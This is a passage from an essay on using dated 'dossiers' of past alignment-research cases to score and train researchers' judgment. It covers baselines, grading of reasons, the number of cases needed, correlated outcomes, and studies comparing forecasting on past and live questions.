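Pastcasting can compare its users with the crowd's forecast at the time. Alignment cases rarely have a crowd forecast, so the preparer has to choose another baseline before the reveal. A coin flip is always available but often too easy to beat. If most new methods lose to simple ones, anyone who gives every new method a 30% chance of winning will do better than a coin flip without knowing anything about the case.

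A more demanding baseline is the success rate in similar cases. The preparer takes, say, ten earlier methods from the same dated list and counts how many beat simple baselines within a year. Another is the median verdict of other people who read the same packet. With five judges, each person's baseline is the median of the other four, so nobody is compared with themselves. With invented numbers, the same verdict of 60% would score as follows:

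| Baseline | Its probability of "yes" | Judge's relative log score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | −0.22 |
| Median of four other judges | 45% | −0.32 |
| Three successes in ten earlier cases | 30% | −0.56 |

The median of other judges is the best choice when available, because those judges had the same evidence and their median shows how hard the case was. For someone working alone, the success rate of earlier methods is better, provided those methods come from a fixed list rather than memory. A language model trained before the vantage date could also be used, with the limits described earlier.

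A prediction market is useful only if its question matches the card's. The Manifold market was on whether at least eight of Casper's ten achievements would happen by late May 2025, and it resolved "no". A "yes" required at least five of the seven hard ones, so using the market's price would have made a "yes" on the card's easier question look far less likely than it was. The preparer would also need the price on 1 June 2024, since the final price reflects the outcome.

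### Grading the reasons

A judge can be right for a bad reason. Someone who gave "yes" 20% because the Anthropic paper got too much attention on social media would have a Brier score of 0.04, but attention is weak evidence of whether a method works. Graders who have not seen the outcome key or the judge's probability should therefore grade the reasons separately.

A simple scheme scores each reason from 0 to 2 on support, relevance and limits. A reason gets 2 for support if it accurately reports evidence from the packet, and 1 if it offers a sensible argument without evidence. It gets 2 for relevance if it bears directly on the question, and 2 for limits if the judge says how far the evidence goes. The last column stays empty until the grades are final.

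| Reason | Support | Relevance | Limits | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features are readable and the method scales | 2 | 1 | 0 | It did not lead to wins on most tasks |
| One feature beat an existing steering method | 2 | 2 | 1 | Simple methods won a much larger test |
| Detectors with few features should cope better with unfamiliar text | 1 | 2 | 0 | Linear probes coped better |

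The total is 11 out of 18. The weakest reason is the claim about readable features, because a method can produce clear features and still perform worse than a simple probe. Casper had made almost exactly this point, and the judge didn't answer it. The steering result was relevant, but it covered only one emotion in one older model, and the phrase "the one steering comparison in the packet" only partly conveys how limited that evidence is.

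The argument about unfamiliar text should still receive its points, even though it turned out to be wrong. Smith and colleagues expected the same thing and chose their task partly for that reason. They hadn't yet run the test on 1 June 2024, so nobody could have looked up the answer.

Two people should grade each case separately and then compare scores. If one gives 11 and the other 5, they should work out which words in the scheme they read differently and rewrite those words before grading the next case. It also helps to mix in forms from judges who reached the opposite conclusion, since a grader who sees only hopeful verdicts may start to guess why they are all hopeful.

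The rest of the form can be graded the same way. The judge's entry under "What would change my mind" was specific enough to check, and Kantamneni and colleagues met its conditions in February 2025, with 113 datasets instead of 20. A judge who followed that entry would have changed their mind that month. The decision to fund six months of head-to-head tests also looks reasonable, despite the poor probability score, because the field lacked such tests in June 2024 and they were worth funding whatever the results.

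## What can the scores say about a researcher's judgment?

A single verdict, such as the invented 60% on sparse autoencoders, can't show whether a judge is any good. After many dossiers, a judge with a good average score may conclude that their judgment is good and that the practice has improved it. These two claims need different evidence, because a test can measure an ability without improving it, as an eye chart does.

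### How many cases does it take?

Suppose the judge answers yes/no questions on which both answers are equally likely. Count a hit whenever the judge gives the true answer a probability above 50%. Someone with no skill hits half the time. A common standard for such a test is a 5% risk of passing someone who is only guessing and an 80% chance of passing someone with real skill. If p₀ is the hit rate from guessing and p₁ is the skilled judge's true rate, the test needs roughly this many independent cases:

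n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. For a true hit rate of 70%, the formula gives (0.823 + 0.386)² / 0.04 ≈ 36.5, or 37 cases, and the judge passes with at least 24 right answers. A true rate of 60% requires 153 cases, because halving the advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number needed.

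| Judge's true hit rate | Rate to beat | Cases needed | Judge's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 37 | 93 |
| 60% | 50% | 153 | 383 |
| 80% | 70% | 119 | 298 |

The last row is for a set in which always answering "no" would be right 70% of the time. The hours cover only reading and judging, at the 2.5 hours per case estimated earlier. Preparing 37 cases would take about 260 more hours.

Real skill usually goes undetected in smaller sets. With ten cases the pass mark is eight, and a researcher with a true hit rate of 70% reaches it only 38% of the time. Telling a researcher with a 70% hit rate from one with a 60% hit rate is harder still and takes about 280 cases if their mistakes are unrelated.

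Scoring probabilities gives more information than counting hits, but it doesn't make up for having few questions. FutureSearch compared its forecasting program with the best rival on 1,810 questions and found a lead of 0.010 in average score, give or take 0.003. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 37 questions it would have been about 0.021, twice the lead. People may differ more than leading programs do, so fewer questions might be enough to compare them.

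An average Brier score also gives little credit for spotting a rare success. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but clueless on the others averages about 0.125. One who is clueless about the rare events but modestly good at the others averages about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. Finding the unlikely idea that works may be the most valuable skill in research, so it makes sense to report a judge's scores on low-probability questions separately.

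### When one event settles many cases

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and alignment cases rarely are. For example, a judge placed at the end of 2018 with twelve dossiers might have to predict whether a method for training game-playing agents will find new users, whether a mathematical theory of ideal agents will attract a second research group, and whether anyone will test a certain safety method on text. The rise of large language models affected the answers to all of these questions. A judge who foresaw it would do well on most of the twelve dossiers, and one who expected game-playing agents to stay central would do badly on most, so each judge's predictions are closer to one guess than to twelve separate ones.

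The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 40 cases in four groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 40 cases provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. The judge would need about 137 cases to match 37 independent ones. The 0.3 is only illustrative, and the real correlation could be higher.

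Scoring also rewards gambling when the questions depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who treats one result of the coming American presidential election as certain. Half the time, this forecaster does extremely well on every question that depends on the election. Among many competitors, someone who gambles this way will probably come top. In a group of twenty judges working from 2018, the winner may just be whoever bet most heavily on language models.

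Their remedy is to test forecasters in several separate periods, changing both the vantage date and the resolution date, so that any one event is uncertain in only one period. For dossiers, this means drawing cases from several years' lists, with one shared date for each list. The number of separate periods is limited because the usable lists begin around 2016 and questions with a three-year horizon soon overlap. A judge who beats the baseline in three periods out of four shows stronger evidence of skill than one who reaches the same average through a single exceptional period.

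### Do past questions predict live performance?

Even a large set of independent cases measures judgment only if people who do well on past questions also do well on open ones. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting programs. In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) found that programs' results on the benchmark's resolved questions were comparable to results from forecasting open questions with live internet access. FutureSearch, which built the benchmark, reports that the rankings matched too.

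The company sells a forecasting program that it developed on these past questions, so it has an interest in that answer, but outsiders score the program in live tournaments. According to FutureSearch's evaluation page, the program ranks first on the newest edition of the benchmark, which has 2,386 questions, and placed second of 284 in a summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus. In thirteen two-week contests between June and November 2026, its rank varied from 1st to 17th, though it was always in the top 6%. The program's success on past questions did carry over to live tournaments, but its rank in any one contest would have been a poor guide to its overall performance.

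Leaks widen the gap between scores on past questions and scores on live ones. In *FinForesight*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three models' scores on past and live questions about American companies, using matching one-week windows. With ordinary search, the average gap was 0.120. Restricting the dates of sources cut it to 0.062, and adding a language model to filter out leaks cut it to 0.029. Live scores on two of the three tasks ran from about 0.58 to 0.86, so the first gap was large and the last fairly small. However, one week is a short test, and similar average scores don't guarantee that the same forecasters would score highest on both past and live questions.

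Chai and colleagues also found that their program's past and live scores agreed, but that comparison rests on a single week. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls tests on past questions useful but error-prone, and does not accept them as proof that any program equals the best human forecasters.

Two differences weaken the comparison with dossiers. FutureSearch's questions resolve within weeks or months, while an alignment question may take three years. And a dossier's judge can't look anything up, which may change who does best. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,417 past questions. When the models did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.131 to 0.143 on the Brier score. When both worked from the same prepared summaries, Gemini won by 0.141 to 0.153. A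 dossier resembles the prepared summaries, so a high score on dossiers is evidence of skill at weighing material that somebody else has gathered, but not of knowing where to look for it.

### Tests with research ideas

Forecasting elections and share prices is quite different from choosing research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and language models could tell which of two ideas from conference papers had worked better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, human experts picked the right one 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a language model trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. A dossier also gives its judge the arguments around an idea, which may help. Still, the result suggests that a true hit rate of 70% is ambitious, and that 37 cases may be far too few.

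Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs. They took methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by results on a shared test, and removed the results from the descriptions. A small model trained on most of the pairs chose correctly on 77.1% of the 869 held back for testing, against 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. An answer counted only if the model chose the same idea when the order was reversed, so guessing separately each time would score 25%, and guessing once per pair and keeping that choice would score 50%.

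The 77.1% probably overstates the model's ability to forecast. The researchers divided the ideas at random within each period, so the training pairs included results from the same years as the test pairs. The model could have learned which kinds of method were winning in those years, which nobody forecasting at the time could have known. Including that information in a dossier would be a leak. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the same model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. One of its variants scored higher, 67.5%, on Wen and colleagues' pairs, so some of what it learned seems to apply to other pairs.

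*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences because few alignment ideas can be ranked on a leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before the discussion, and 68% of the time after it for judgments they felt strongly about. *TASTE* then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, for which the estimated agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60% of these pairs, plus or minus about 10 points.

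Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing, so a model or a person could score well on TASTE by sharing the experts' mistakes. The 53% is perhaps the most useful number for a dossier, because if experienced researchers hardly agree on first reading, a mentor's rating of an idea is very noisy feedback. That is more reason to use outcomes where they exist.

Citation speed is another possible measure, and it doesn't require a panel of experts. But it favours methods that other people can quickly reuse, and a paper can gather citations because it is convenient or because many people are refuting it. On a verdict form, it is evidence only of uptake.

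A selection test for young researchers comes closer to measuring people. MATS, a fellowship, places about 120 people with AI safety mentors each round. Many applicants for the summer 2026 round took an optional test in which they assessed an imaginary research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) covers 393 of them and reports that an applicant whom a mentor ranked had a 63% chance of having outscored one whom no mentor ranked (95% confidence interval 57% to 69%). A composite score from the application materials did about equally well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the test apparently measured something different.

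The analysis names no author and isn't on MATS's own website, so its figures deserve less trust than those in a signed report. It also implies that mentors could see the test scores, and if so, the scores may have influenced the rankings they were supposed to predict. And a ranking is only a mentor's opinion of an applicant. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the summary of the same project, reports that over three rounds, a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the admitted applicants' work. Part of the reason may be that mentors rated only admitted applicants, most of whom had done well on the test, and a taste test could have the same problem.

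### Does practice improve judgment?

Users' impressions are weak evidence of whether this kind of practice helps. One person commenting on *Introducing Pastcasting* found the tool hard to use and wasn't sure it helped more than doing lots of forecasting on other sites. Another had hardly used it but thought it seemed the right way to improve quickly at longer-term forecasting. Neither was a heavy user, and Olah's belief that his own exercises helped is also only an impression.

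Liptay and colleagues cite a randomised trial, published by Chang and others in 2016, in which teaching people forecasting principles made their forecasts 6–12% more accurate. The principles include comparing a case with similar ones and asking afterwards what went wrong. But the trial tested instruction in principles, so it can't show how much repeated practice on old cases would add, or whether the benefit would extend to choosing research.

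Programs do improve with solved cases. Mule and colleagues' small model got only 20% of its test pairs right before training. But it learned from 10,619 pairs, and a person spending 2.5 hours on each would need more than 13 years of full-time work. FutureSearch can also rerun a revised program on the same questions, whereas a person remembers the answers. But FutureSearch warns that a team can fit its program too closely to a benchmark, and it relies on live tournaments as the final check.

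A trial with people could settle the matter for dossiers. The organisers would recruit researchers early in their careers and assign them at random to three groups:

- The first judges 20 dossiers, seeing the outcome and a score after each.
- The second reads the same packets and outcome keys together, without giving verdicts.
- The third spends the same 50 hours on its usual research.

The second group matters because anyone who works through 20 dossiers learns a good deal of the field's history. If the first two groups do equally well, the history helped and committing verdicts added nothing.

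Afterwards, everybody would forecast the same 40 or so open questions about current alignment ideas, drawn from several areas. The organisers would score the forecasts over the next two years, and graders who didn't know which group each person was in would mark the reasons given. The questions must be open ones because a test on more old cases might reward people for getting used to the format. By the standard used above, comparing two groups would take about 50 people in each to detect a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) and about 310 to detect a small one (d = 0.2). The field is so small that it could hardly supply this many people, so the organisers would have to recruit students or researchers from neighbouring fields. Preparing the dossiers would be easier, taking about 140 hours for all 20.

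### Luck, change and hands-on knowledge

Each case has only one outcome, so a judge who gave an idea a well-founded 20% chance will look wrong whenever that chance comes up. This makes the score on any single case an unreliable measure of judgment. When Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of a program's worst forecasts, chosen because either the outcome or a more accurate program contradicted them, the experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24. Luck evens out over many independent cases, but a judge with ten dossiers will learn more from the marks for their reasons than from their average score.

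A harder objection is that the field has changed too much for its old lessons to apply. A judge who works through cases from 2019 to 2024 may conclude that simple methods usually beat clever ones, and then dismiss a clever method that new models have made practical. Liptay's experts found a recurring error of this kind, in which the program kept extrapolating from past frequencies after something had disrupted the process behind them. Recent vantage dates reduce the danger, as does asking after each reveal what would have to change for the same argument to fail today. But only live forecasts can show whether a lesson still holds, so a judge should make some alongside the dossiers.

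Documents also leave out much of what good researchers know from experience. Someone who has trained sparse autoencoders knows how often they fail for dull reasons, and may have an intuition about a chart that no paper explains. A dossier can restore a little of this if the judge is allowed to spend an afternoon running a small experiment with code and models that were available at the vantage date. A researcher at the time could have done the same, so the result isn't a leak. But the experiment adds to the time the judge needs, and it can't replace months of working on a method. A skilled experimenter may therefore score no better on dossiers than a good reader, and a laboratory that used the scores for hiring could reject an experimenter it needed.
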